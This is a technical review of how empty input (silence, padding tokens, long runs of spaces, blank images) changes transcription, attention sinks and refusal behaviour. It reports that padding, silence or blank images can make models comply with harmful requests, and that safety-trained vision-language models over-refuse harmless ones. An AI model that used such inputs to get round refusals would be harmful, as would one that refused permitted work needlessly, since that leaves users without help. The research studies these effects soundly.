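Wang and colleagues switched off Whisper's attention heads to see which ones contributed to its invented text. Each decoder layer has 20 heads, numbered 0 to 19. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced the share of city sounds for which Whisper produced any text from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.1% to 3.6%.

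Each of the paper's three "crazy heads" is a number that refers to one head in every layer. Whisper large-v3 has 32 decoder layers, so the three numbers cover 96 of its 640 decoder heads. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so the result doesn't isolate a small mechanism. The effects also didn't simply add together, since switching off a fourth number raised the rate to 28.9%.

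Wang and colleagues then kept all the heads but trained only the ones with those three numbers, using 105 hours of audio without speech paired with empty transcripts. This lowered the rate of invented output to 15.5% and left the word error rate almost unchanged at 2.2%. When they trained the whole decoder the same way, it stopped inventing text but also stopped transcribing speech, with a word error rate of 100%.

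Changes elsewhere in the network can also reduce invented text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala edited hidden states in a single decoder layer, which lowered large-v3's rate of invented text on environmental sounds from 44% to 8%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports that editing the encoder's vectors before decoding begins also lowers the rate.

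Zolkepli trained small add-on weights for Whisper and found that adding them to both the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer reduced invented text more than adding them to attention alone, in all 15 comparisons. The two studies used different training data and different measures of success, so they don't directly contradict each other. Together, they suggest that the tendency to write during silence is spread across much of the network.

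### Learning when to stay quiet

Training a recognizer on silence can make it ignore real speech, as Wang's whole-decoder test showed. Zolkepli found a milder case in a Malay version of Whisper whose developers had added audio without speech to its training data. It wrote words for 16.7% of the room-tone clips, compared with 59.5% for its base model. But when the audio contained a spoken phrase such as "thank you for watching", it transcribed the phrase correctly 41% of the time, compared with 68% for the base model. Some of that loss probably comes from its specialization in Malay, since the test covered 83 languages.

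To teach models to distinguish spoken phrases from audio without speech, Zolkepli used synthetic voices to create 22,845 recordings of phrases that Whisper often invents. The training data combined these recordings with silence and noise that had empty transcripts. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained without the recordings. Adding the recordings reduced invented text on real audio without speech in 31 pairs and improved recognition of the phrases when they were spoken in 32.

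The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips (2.4%) and recognized 83% of the spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original Whisper. It also invented words for 48% of a harder set of real recordings, which Zolkepli had selected because Whisper failed on them. The training raised the model's character error rate across 58 languages from 0.31 to 0.40.

Software can also remove silence before Whisper receives the recording. In Barański's tests, a voice detector called Silero reduced the share of faulty transcripts from 21.3% to 0.2%. But Wang and colleagues report that a later version of Silero correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

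Newer commercial recognizers appear to do better. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*, OpenAI reports that its December 2025 transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. OpenAI gives only the relative improvement, so how often the model still hallucinates is unknown.

### Silence and refusals

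No 2026 study appears to have tested whether silence alone changes how often a model refuses. *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found that adding silent audio to harmful written questions changed how often two early Qwen audio models gave harmful answers, but had little effect on two SALMONN models. The paper measured answers only to harmful questions, so it is unclear whether silence changed the models' overall readiness to refuse or their ability to recognize harm.

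Recent safety studies of audio models address other questions. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) compares written and spoken requests and reports that models still refuse most openly harmful requests when they are spoken. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless spoken requests. It includes background sounds, but they give context that helps explain each request.

*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found that refusals in audio models depend mostly on the middle and late layers of the language model, and hardly at all on the component that connects the audio encoder to it. Silence could therefore affect refusals, as a blank image does, if it changes the hidden states in those layers. Researchers could test this by sending the borderline requests from the blank-image study with and without five seconds of silence.

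## Are attention sinks the cause?

Attention sinks could explain some of the harm from padding at the very start of a prompt, and perhaps the sudden loss of accuracy after thousands of spaces. They can't explain why filler tokens help, and they only partly fit the blank-image results. No study appears to have added padding, spaces, a blank image or silence and then measured both the sinks and the answers, so the link is inferred.

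### How the first token becomes a sink

Some of the many attention heads in a layer respond only to specific patterns. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe. Most positions don't follow an apostrophe, but the softmax still makes the head's weights sum to one. At those positions, the head puts its weight on the start token, a special token that many models place before every input.

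A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the start token's value vector is close to zero. If the start token acts as a sink and receives 95% of the attention weight, the output shrinks to roughly a twentieth of its usual size, so the head is effectively turned off and barely changes the hidden state.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) explains why the first token becomes an attention sink. Under causal attention, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token is the only one that every token can attend to.

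Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, examined the first token in Llama-3-8B. From an early layer onward, its hidden state is far larger than those of other tokens because a few of its numbers, called massive activations, are extremely high. But its key and value vectors are unusually small. The token still gets a high attention score because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, which makes cos *θ* large in the product *q·k* = |*q*||*k*| cos *θ*.

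Gu and colleagues also defined a sink rate, the share of heads that give the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama-3-8B, this rate was 99% for natural text and 91% for random tokens, so sinks don't require meaningful text.

The network still has to recognize which token is first. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama models can do this because the first token attends only to itself. Every other token's attention output averages several different vectors, which makes it less distinctive. The feed-forward parts of the first two layers then amplify the first token's unmixed output into massive activations.

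GPT-2 uses a different mechanism. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced it in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* by altering one component at a time. The first layer's feed-forward part turns the learned vector for position 1 into massive activations. Later layers add a fixed vector, the query bias, to every query, and this bias lines up with the key that those activations produce.

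| Change to GPT-2 | Average attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | 56.1% |
| Query bias set to zero | 25.1% |
| Vector for position 1 replaced with that for position 2 | 1.7% |

In GPT-2, the sink therefore depends on the position vector and hardly on the token. Other models without a query bias or without position vectors still develop sinks, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces them all.

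### What happens without a sink

Xiao and colleagues discovered the importance of the first tokens while trying to save memory. They ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and kept the keys and values of only the most recent 1,024 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between.

| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
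| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Line breaks in the first positions worked almost as well as the original words, so the model needed tokens there but not any particular content. The damage from dropping the first tokens varied between models. In a similar test, dropping them raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

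Barbero and colleagues argue that models need sinks to prevent over-mixing. Attention blends information between tokens at every layer, and too much blending makes the tokens' hidden states alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the same problem in a related type of network to stirring dollops of paint until only one color remains. A sink slows the blending by switching heads off. Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's hidden states when they had removed the start token.

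Over-mixing should be worse in larger models and longer texts, and sinks are more common in both. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model. Small models trained on passages of only 128 tokens formed almost no sinks.

Barbero and colleagues also trained models with 120 million parameters and then removed the start token. Peng and colleagues did the same with larger published models. Loss here is the logarithm of perplexity.

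| Model | Sink rate, with → without start token | Loss, with → without start token |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, start token always first in training | 90.8% → 0.05% | 2.69 → 7.56 |
| Small model, no fixed start token in training | 65.1% → 65.2% | 2.69 → 2.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% → 89.4% | 2.66 → 2.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 1.9% | 2.44 → 2.39 |

Losing its attention sink doesn't always make a model worse at predicting text. The first small model lost its sink and could no longer predict text, with perplexity rising from about 15 to 1,900. Mistral-7B also lost its sink, but its predictions improved slightly.

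Text length may explain part of the contrast. Peng and colleagues used at most 64 tokens, too few for much over-mixing, while Barbero and colleagues used 512 to 2,048. The models' training also differed. Mistral's attention reaches back only a limited distance, so during training the model often processed text with the start token out of range. The small model always had its start token in training, so some of its collapse without the token may simply reflect an unfamiliar input.

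Models can also work without sinks if they have another way to switch heads off. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes gated attention, which lets a head reduce its output to zero. In one set of 1-billion-parameter models that Peng and colleagues trained, gating cut the sink rate from 54% to 0.5% and raised the average score on five tests from 52.3% to 54.6%.

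### Padding at the front of the prompt

If attention sinks cause the effects of empty input, padding before the start token should do the most harm, because it changes which token comes first. An empty token late in the input should do little harm, because causal masking prevents it from changing the first token's hidden state.

A single padding token at the front could become the new sink, as Xiao's line breaks did. In a row of identical tokens at the front, the first copy attends only to itself, and each later copy averages identical value vectors and gets the same result. Gu and colleagues prove that in models with rotary position embedding, such as Llama, all these copies have the same hidden state at every layer. They all develop massive activations, so the model has many sinks instead of one.

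Many attention sinks could leave little attention for the request. For example, if a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and each further copy of that token gets the same score, the share left for the request shrinks with each copy.

| Identical tokens at the front | Attention left for everything else |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 3% |
| 128 | 0.2% |

Real losses would be less regular, because rotary embedding makes each copy's score depend on its distance. A head that finds a strong match also starts with far less than 80% of its attention on the sink.

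In the closest published test of this idea, Peng and colleagues repeated the start token. Using eight start tokens instead of one raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 2.66 to 2.93 and Llama-3.2-1B's from 3.22 to 3.92. The smaller model thus gave the correct next token about half its former probability on average. When the team instead removed the start token and repeated the first word of the text eight times, the losses rose by only 0.11 and 0.34. The increase therefore depends on which token is repeated as well as on the number of copies. The team measured sinks with and without the start token, but not for each number of copies.

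Himelstein and colleagues placed unmasked padding before the prompt, where attention sinks should matter most. If the padding drew attention away from the prompt, that would fit Llama-2-7B's empty answer after eight padding tokens. It might also explain why Llama-3.1-8B complied with most harmful requests after 128, if too little attention remained for the request. They measured how far the padding moved the hidden states and the refusal direction, but not how the models distributed their attention.

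Other results from the same study fit the attention-sink explanation less well. The chat version of Llama-2-13B gave much worse answers with four or more padding tokens, yet the base version performed well in Xiao's test with four line breaks at the front. The tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that the choice of padding token caused some of the harm. Qwen models have no start token, so any first token should work as a sink, but padding still severely affected Qwen2.5-1.5B. It affected Qwen2.5-7B less.

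Attention sinks are one possible explanation for Gemma's resilience. Removing Gemma 7B's start token makes its attention much more even, which suggests that its sink depends on that token. If the sink follows the token to any position, padding in front of the token would not disturb the sink. But sinks could explain both harm in models whose sink depends on position and the lack of harm in models whose sink depends on the token, so this explanation can fit almost any result until someone measures the sinks.

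Sinks offer a more specific explanation for the GPT-2 user's failed example, in which four correctly masked padding tokens led the model to repeat "hello". The padding occupied positions 1 to 4, so no unmasked token had the vector for position 1. In Ran-Milo's experiment, replacing that vector nearly eliminated the sink. GPT-2 may therefore have processed the sentence with almost no sink, although nobody measured its attention in that example.

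Tests that put the same meaningless tokens in different positions don't support the prediction that they do the most harm at the front. In the study of slashes by Shi and colleagues, such tokens did far more damage at a random position or at the end than at the very start. Tokens in the later positions must have done harm for other reasons, which clearly outweighed any disturbance of the sink.

### A long run of one token

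Repeating one token many times can create new sinks, even late in the input. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, studied models that drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat a word many times. As the run of repeated words grows, the text before it has less influence on the attention output at the last repetition, which approaches what the word would produce alone as the first token of an input. The network then processes the repeated word as if it were a first token and gives it massive activations.

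Llama-1-7B needed about 450 repeats for this to happen, Llama-2-7B 1,000, Mistral-7B 1,200 and Llama-3-8B 4,000. In Llama-2, two neurons in the second layer produced most of the effect. When Yona and colleagues switched them off, the repeated words lost their unusually large hidden states. Holding one of these neurons at its normal value also stopped the drift in the examples they published, with little change on standard tests. This is the best evidence that unwanted sinks can change a model's output, although Yona and colleagues did not report how often the repair works.

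A long row of spaces might create new attention sinks in the same way. When Liu tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, MMLU scores dropped sharply somewhere between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens of spaces. Jang and colleagues saw a similar drop in Llama-3.1-8B between 1,024 and 2,048 spaces. New sinks would explain why scores fell so suddenly, and why neutral prose of the same length did little harm, since prose doesn't repeat one token.

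The match is only approximate, however. In Yona's experiment, Llama-3-8B needed more repeats than the number of spaces that made the closely related Llama-3.1-8B fail. Some words, including "dust", never became sinks in Llama-2 no matter how often they were repeated. Yona and colleagues did not report results for spaces. Switching off the same neurons while a model reads thousands of spaces would directly test whether attention sinks cause the failure.

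### Filler after the question

Attention sinks can't explain the large gains from filler in DeepSeek V3. The filler came after the question, so it could not change the first token's hidden state. The filler's own hidden states carried facts specific to each question, while an ordinary first-token sink holds almost no information specific to the input. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) found that the first token's state was nearly the same for every input in two Qwen vision-language models.

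Sinks could, however, complicate the test by Baherwani and colleagues in which filler still helped Qwen3-235B after they blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything earlier was enough to turn it into a sink. The block in the filler test may have turned at least the first filler token into a sink too. If so, the small gain could come from a sink that the experimenters created by accident, and ordinary filler might help for a different reason.

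### Sinks among image tokens

A blank image placed after the request can't change the first token's state either, but some of the image's tokens may become sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) compared six ways of detecting such tokens in ten vision-language models. The only one that worked was checking whether an image token's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key. Sinks also form in the middle of the input in models that process speech and video together. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) reports that rotating such a token's hidden state away from the start token's direction removed the sink, and rotating an ordinary token's hidden state toward that direction created one. Silence might produce similar sinks, but the study didn't test it.

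A blank white canvas may be especially likely to produce sinks because it resembles the padded areas of images, which *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) treats as sinks.

Two findings about blank images fit this account. Zhang and colleagues found that photographs and white canvases had similar effects in most models. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the image tokens that become sinks in the language model are nearly identical across images, which could explain the similarity. Canvas size also made little difference in Qwen3-VL-2B, as one would expect if a small, fixed set of sink tokens caused the effect.

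*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* provides the main evidence against attention sinks being the cause. When researchers removed the part of an image sink's key that resembled the text sink's key, the attention returned to the text sink and the models' answers stayed the same. The image sinks had apparently taken attention from another sink rather than from useful words. Responses to borderline requests might still be more sensitive to this edit than those answers were, which researchers could test by repeating it with a blank image and Zhang's requests.

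Some image sinks do carry information. Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *To Sink or Not to Sink*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which a separate vision encoder processes the image before the language model receives it. The encoder typically produced exceptionally large vectors for three to five tokens per image. On average, each of these tokens received 1.13% of the answer's attention, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary image token.

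To learn what these tokens held, the team isolated them from the rest of the input and had the language model turn them into words. For pictures of cats, many of the words were related to cats, while ordinary image tokens produced far fewer relevant words. The sinks also worked well as the model's only visual input for questions about a whole scene, but removing them improved the results for questions about small details. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, however, reports that the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks and develops others of its own.

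An image sink that holds a summary could signal that an image is present, and this might change the model's refusals. The cause would then be the information in those tokens, and the large share of attention would only help to deliver it. The attention-blocking test by Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two, because it hid every image token at once. The test does make sinks in the last layers an unlikely cause, because blocking the image in only the last nine layers of Qwen3-VL-8B made no clear difference to refusals. *SAGE* (2026) found that attention settles on the same image regions in the final layers as in the early ones, whatever the prompt.

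The amount of attention a sink receives is also a poor predictor of its effect on answers. Zhu and colleagues let the first token read the whole prompt at one layer, which reduced the attention it received later by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet average accuracy exceeded that of the best alternative method by 3.6 points in Llama and only 1.4 in Qwen, although the two models were evaluated on different tests. Sinks also don't explain why a blank image makes some models refuse more often and others less often, since a head that switches off favors neither refusing nor answering.

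## Do empty inputs act as cues learned in training?

Training data may explain why a blank image makes some models refuse more often and others less often, which attention sinks can't explain. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 whose refusal rates changed in opposite directions differ mainly in about 3,000 training examples. Two-thirds of those examples taught the stricter version to refuse a request that came with a picture. For most other models, nobody has checked whether the training data matches the direction of the change.

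### Unfamiliar input or familiar cue

Researchers often attribute such effects to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those in its training data. The term covers two explanations. If an empty input is unfamiliar, the model has never learned how to respond to it, so its trained abilities and tendencies, including its tendency to refuse, should weaken. A familiar input may instead act as a cue for the behavior that accompanied it in training.

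The explanations sometimes predict the same result.

| Pictures in the training data | Prediction if a blank image is unfamiliar | Prediction if a picture is a learned cue |
|---|---|---|
| Came almost only with helpful answers | Fewer refusals than with text alone | Fewer refusals than with text alone |
| Often came with refusals of risky requests | About as many refusals as with text alone | More refusals than with text alone |

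A drop in refusals therefore does little to show whether the model is responding to a cue learned in training or only to an unfamiliar input. A rise is stronger evidence of a learned cue, because unfamiliarity alone gives no reason to expect more refusals.

Empty inputs probably act as learned cues in some cases and as unfamiliar inputs in others. Llama-2-7B produces word fragments after 16 unmasked padding tokens, as one would expect from an unfamiliar input. Whisper tends to write "thanks for watching" during silence, which looks more like a response to a cue learned in training.

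### A paragraph break before "Okay"

The best evidence that nearly meaningless characters can act as cues comes from Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They studied base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as chat assistants. They supplied the first few characters of each answer and let the model write the rest.

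In the refusal test, the open model Olmo-3-7B responded eight times to each of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that sounded similar. Another model labelled the responses.

| Opening supplied | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| A space, then "Okay," | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| A paragraph break, then "Okay," | 81.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
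| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |

The paragraph break in the paper is a single token made of a period and two line breaks, so the change involves punctuation as well as whitespace. The change more than doubled refusals of unsafe requests and nearly eliminated harmful answers.

Olmo's training data may explain why it responds differently to "Okay" after a paragraph break than after a space. The data include 148,607 reasoning traces, machine-written examples of working through a problem, and about 83% of them begin with "Okay". After a paragraph break and "Okay", Olmo tended to write in the style of these traces. When asked how to commit a massacre, it called this "a serious and illegal question" and then refused. After a space and "Okay", it often gave instructions immediately. Its answers averaged about 600 tokens with the break and 140 with the space.

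A blank image mostly moves the refusal threshold, but replacing the space with the break also made Olmo much better at separating unsafe requests from safe ones, probably because it considered each request before answering. Applied to the table, the signal detection formulas give a refusal threshold 0.41 lower with the break than with the space, and a sensitivity of 2.6 instead of 1.0.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the training data cause such effects, using mathematics problems instead of refusals. They took an earlier saved version of Olmo and repeated part of its training on edited data. In one edit, they replaced "okay" everywhere with an arbitrary word, "chicken", which then became a cue for careful reasoning. When they started the model's answers with a paragraph break and "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems, compared with 2.4% after training on the unedited data.

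Removing "okay" from this stage of training did not stop it from working as a cue, possibly because Olmo had learned the association earlier. To reverse the effect, the team had to pair the word with something else, so they replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in many short documents. The retrained model then responded to the opening "Okay," by writing a new question. Its accuracy with that opening was 0.2%, compared with 31.9% after training on the unedited data.

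The same method also worked with an instruction in the prompt. After the team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training data, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" raised accuracy to 17%, about as high as "Think step by step" did.

These results show that training can give an arbitrary string a specific effect, but they don't show that spaces or blank images in a user's request work this way. The refusal test put the openings in the model's answer, where a few tokens have unusual influence over refusal. The effect also reversed in two Qwen3 base models, where the paragraph break and "Okay" lowered refusals of unsafe requests. Different training data could explain this, but the team did not examine Qwen's data, so the learned-cue explanation did not predict the reversal.

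### Two versions of LLaVA-1.5

Two models released with *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) provide a closer test for blank images. Both are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, built on the same language model.

For the Clean version, the team searched LLaVA's training data with an automatic safety classifier, removed the 247 harmful examples it found and trained the model again. For the Mixed version, they kept the original data and added VLGuard, a safety dataset of 2,000 pictures. Each of its 977 harmful pictures comes with one request and a refusal. Each of its 1,023 harmless pictures comes with a safe request that the model should answer and an unsafe one that it should refuse. VLGuard therefore has about 3,000 examples, all with a picture, and 2,000 of them are refusals.

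Zhang and colleagues measured how a blank image affects both versions. A lower threshold means that a model refuses more.

| | Clean | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, without → with the image | 20.9% → 4.8% | 56.8% → 71.9% |
| Harmful requests refused, without → with the image | 61.8% → 29.3% | 87.2% → 95.4% |
| Threshold, without → with the image | 0.25 → 1.10 | −0.65 → −1.13 |
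| Threshold shift | −0.85 | +0.48 |

The image takes up the same number of tokens in both versions, and neutral text of that length barely moved either threshold (−0.09 and +0.08). Length is therefore unlikely to have caused the contrast.

The Mixed version is stricter than the Clean one by 0.90 without an image and by 2.23 with one. VLGuard thus seems to have made the model more cautious in general, and especially when a picture was present. The model's refusals with a blank image rose well above those with text alone, as the learned-cue explanation predicts. If the added examples had only made its existing refusals carry over to pictures, the two should have roughly matched.

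The Mixed version probably learned to refuse when a picture accompanies a request that sounds risky. A picture alone can't be the cue, because Zong and colleagues put VLGuard's share of the training data at 0.3%, so the data included many pictures with ordinary answers. All of Zhang's requests sound risky, including the harmless ones.

This evidence comes from a single pair of models. The Mixed version's data also kept the harmful examples that the team removed for the Clean version, although these should have made the Mixed version looser rather than stricter. The blank image moved the internal refusal signal only in the Clean version, so the two shifts may come from different mechanisms.

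### White images after safety training

*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that two newer models, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, also refused more with a white image after training on VLGuard. The study tested them with safe instructions in three forms.

| Input | Refused by Qwen2-VL-7B | Refused by InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
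| Instruction only | 17.6% | 38.0% |
| With a related picture | 32.6% | 42.5% |
| With a white image | 42.2% | 48.7% |

The team did not test a white image before the training, so some of the gap may have existed already. However, both models responded correctly to more than 99% of the safe instructions with a related picture before the training, so they can have refused very few. The training therefore caused almost all of the later refusals with related pictures, and probably many of those with the white image.

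More pictures also seemed to make the problem worse. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 7 points on a test with one picture per question and 17 points on a test with several. The tests differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive. Most of the failed answers that the team examined began with "I'm sorry".

Ding and colleagues then changed the answers in VLGuard and kept its pictures and requests. A larger model rewrote each of the 2,000 refusals so that it explained why the input was unsafe before giving a safe response. After training on this version, Qwen2-VL-7B responded correctly to 91% of the safe instructions with related pictures, up from 64% with the original answers. InternVL2.5-8B improved from 63% to 88%.

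Both versions made the models equally familiar with the pictures, so the difference came from what the models learned to do when they saw those pictures. The team did not repeat the white-image test with the rewritten answers, which would have shown whether the same holds for an empty picture.

### Evidence that images are unfamiliar

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) provide the main support for the unfamiliarity explanation in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They argue that a vision-language model gets its safety training from its language model, which learned to refuse from text alone. Adding an image moves the hidden states away from the region that training covered, so the model refuses less.

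To test this, they sent 1,110 harmful requests to three models in five forms. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |
| Blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| Picture with added noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| Caption in place of the picture | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |

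A text caption describing the picture had little effect, but a blank image did about as much damage as the original picture. The harm evidently came almost entirely from the presence of an image rather than its content. In a plot of the models' hidden states, inputs with an image formed a separate group from text-only inputs.

Separate groups don't prove that the images were unfamiliar, because a model can represent two familiar kinds of input very differently. LLaVA was trained on many pictures, but few came with harmful requests and most came with helpful answers, so the learned-cue explanation also predicts the drop in safety. Liu and colleagues tested only harmful requests and three closely related models, so their experiment could not reveal models that become stricter.

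### Correcting the hidden states

Liu's team also proposed a correction. They estimate the image's effect by comparing a request's hidden state without an image and with a meaningless one, then reverse it:

$$h^*=h_{\text{image}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{blank}})$$

Here *h*<sub>image</sub> is the hidden state with the real picture, *h*<sub>text</sub> is the hidden state with the request alone, *h*<sub>blank</sub> is the hidden state with a meaningless image, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original pictures, calculating the correction separately for each request cut unsafe answers from 61.5% to 3.2%. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by about two points.

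A blank image makes Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct refuse more often. When Zhang's team subtracted the image's average effect, refusals fell. This correction would work whether the image is unfamiliar or a learned cue, since it moves the model back toward its text-only state either way.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compares several such corrections on five models, at three layers each. Its version of Liu's method uses the difference between refused and answered text requests, not the vector Liu's team used. Another candidate, the average change caused by a harmless image, is much closer to Liu's original.

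That candidate had a real but uneven effect. LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 16% of 63 requests with attack images attached. Applying the correction at its middle layer raised the rate to 62%, while a random change of equal size left it at 16%. The correction clearly beat the random change in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer. However, no method was best across all models, and telling the model to ignore the image restored slightly more refusals on average than the correction did (27 points, compared with 22).

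The size of these gains depends heavily on the method of counting refusals. Yin and colleagues mainly looked for refusal phrases at the start of the answer, and by that measure the average gain was 41 points in their main test of this correction. When a language model judged the answers instead, it counted most of them as refusals even without the correction, and the average gain was only 8 points.

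Transferring the correction between LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B restored almost no refusals, and the two models' directions were nearly unrelated. This result is little evidence of why images affect refusal, because there is no reason to expect separately trained models to use the same direction for the same thing.

The audit included only requests that a model refused when they were sent as plain text. Adding an image could therefore reduce refusals but not increase them, so the audit can't show how well the unfamiliarity explanation accounts for models that become stricter.

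### What a model answers by default

A model given an empty input might also fall back on a default. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used content-free text to measure such defaults in GPT-3, an early large language model. They showed the model one negative and one positive film review with labels, then asked it to label "N/A". An unbiased model would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

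GPT-3's default had several sources. The model favored labels that appeared often in the prompt's examples or near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training text. When it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Only the preference for common words comes directly from the training data, so a default isn't always a learned cue.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for the default by dividing each label's probability by the probability it received for "N/A". Suppose a review scores 55% positive and 45% negative. Dividing by the "N/A" probabilities, 61.8% and 38.2%, gives 0.89 and 1.18, so the corrected label is negative. Across their tests, this raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

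In these experiments, "N/A" replaced the text the model had to judge, but a blank image leaves the request in place. Researchers could adapt the method by pairing a blank image with a content-free request and measuring how strongly the model leans toward refusal. If this tendency predicted which models become stricter on real requests, measuring it would be useful even without access to their training data.

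### Can training data predict the direction?

Distribution shift explains little if people choose the version that fits after seeing the result. They can say that a model became looser because its safety training did not cover images, or stricter because images came with refusals in training. Zhang's team found clear shifts in both directions, but these two explanations together would have fitted any mix of shifts equally well.

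InternVL3.5-8B's behavior is particularly hard to explain as a response to a learned cue. A blank image shifted its threshold by +0.15 with reasoning on and −0.26 with reasoning off, although the weights and training data were the same. A learned cue could still be responsible if images accompanied different behavior in the two modes during training, but testing this would require checking the training data.

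Researchers could test the explanations directly by training four copies of one model on the same risky-sounding requests, with the same answers and refusals. The copies would differ only in which training examples include a blank image.

| Copy | Blank images in training | Shift predicted by a learned cue |
|---|---|---|
| A | Mostly with refusals | Toward refusal |
| B | Mostly with answers | Away from refusal |
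| C | Equally often with both | Close to zero |
| D | None | Same as before the training |

If unfamiliarity is the cause, copies A, B and C should shift less than copy D, because all three have seen blank images. The experiment would take little compute, since Zong's team trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples in less than an hour on two graphics processors.

Any model would probably learn a cue that predicted refusal perfectly, so the researchers should also test much weaker pairings, down to VLGuard's share of 0.3%. They should train each copy several times. They should also include photographs in the final test to see whether a cue learned from blank images extends to other pictures.

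Ding's team has already trained two models that could provide a first check of the learned-cue explanation. They trained one on text-only safety examples, two-thirds of which involved harmful requests, and attached an all-black image to each example. They trained the other, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, on VLGuard. Before that training, a blank image makes MiMo-VL-7B-RL much more permissive, so the learned-cue explanation predicts that training on VLGuard should shrink or reverse this shift. No one appears to have tested either model with and without a blank image.

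If such experiments succeeded, they would show that training can set the direction of the effect, but not that it did so in existing models. To test that, researchers would need models with public training data. They could count how often risky requests in the data end in refusal with and without a picture, record whether they expect a blank image to raise or lower each model's refusal rate, and only then run the test.

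## Should a model be required to ignore empty content?

It is reasonable to require a model to make the same decision with and without an empty input, unless the input gives it a reason to decide differently. Requiring identical wording would be too strict, because it would stop the model from mentioning that an attachment is blank. Requiring identical computation would be even stricter, because almost any addition the model can read would change its computation.

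### Three strengths of invariance

Invariance means that a given change to the input leaves something else unchanged. For an empty input, there are three candidates for what should stay the same.

| Strength | What must stay the same |
|---|---|
| Identical computation | Every hidden state that leads to the answer |
| Identical probabilities | The probability of every possible next token |
| Identical decision | Whether the answer is right, or whether the model refuses |

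At temperature 0, if the computation is the same, the probabilities and the decision are too, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a blank image lowers the probability that an answer opens with "Sure" from 70% to 65%, the model still opens with "Sure".

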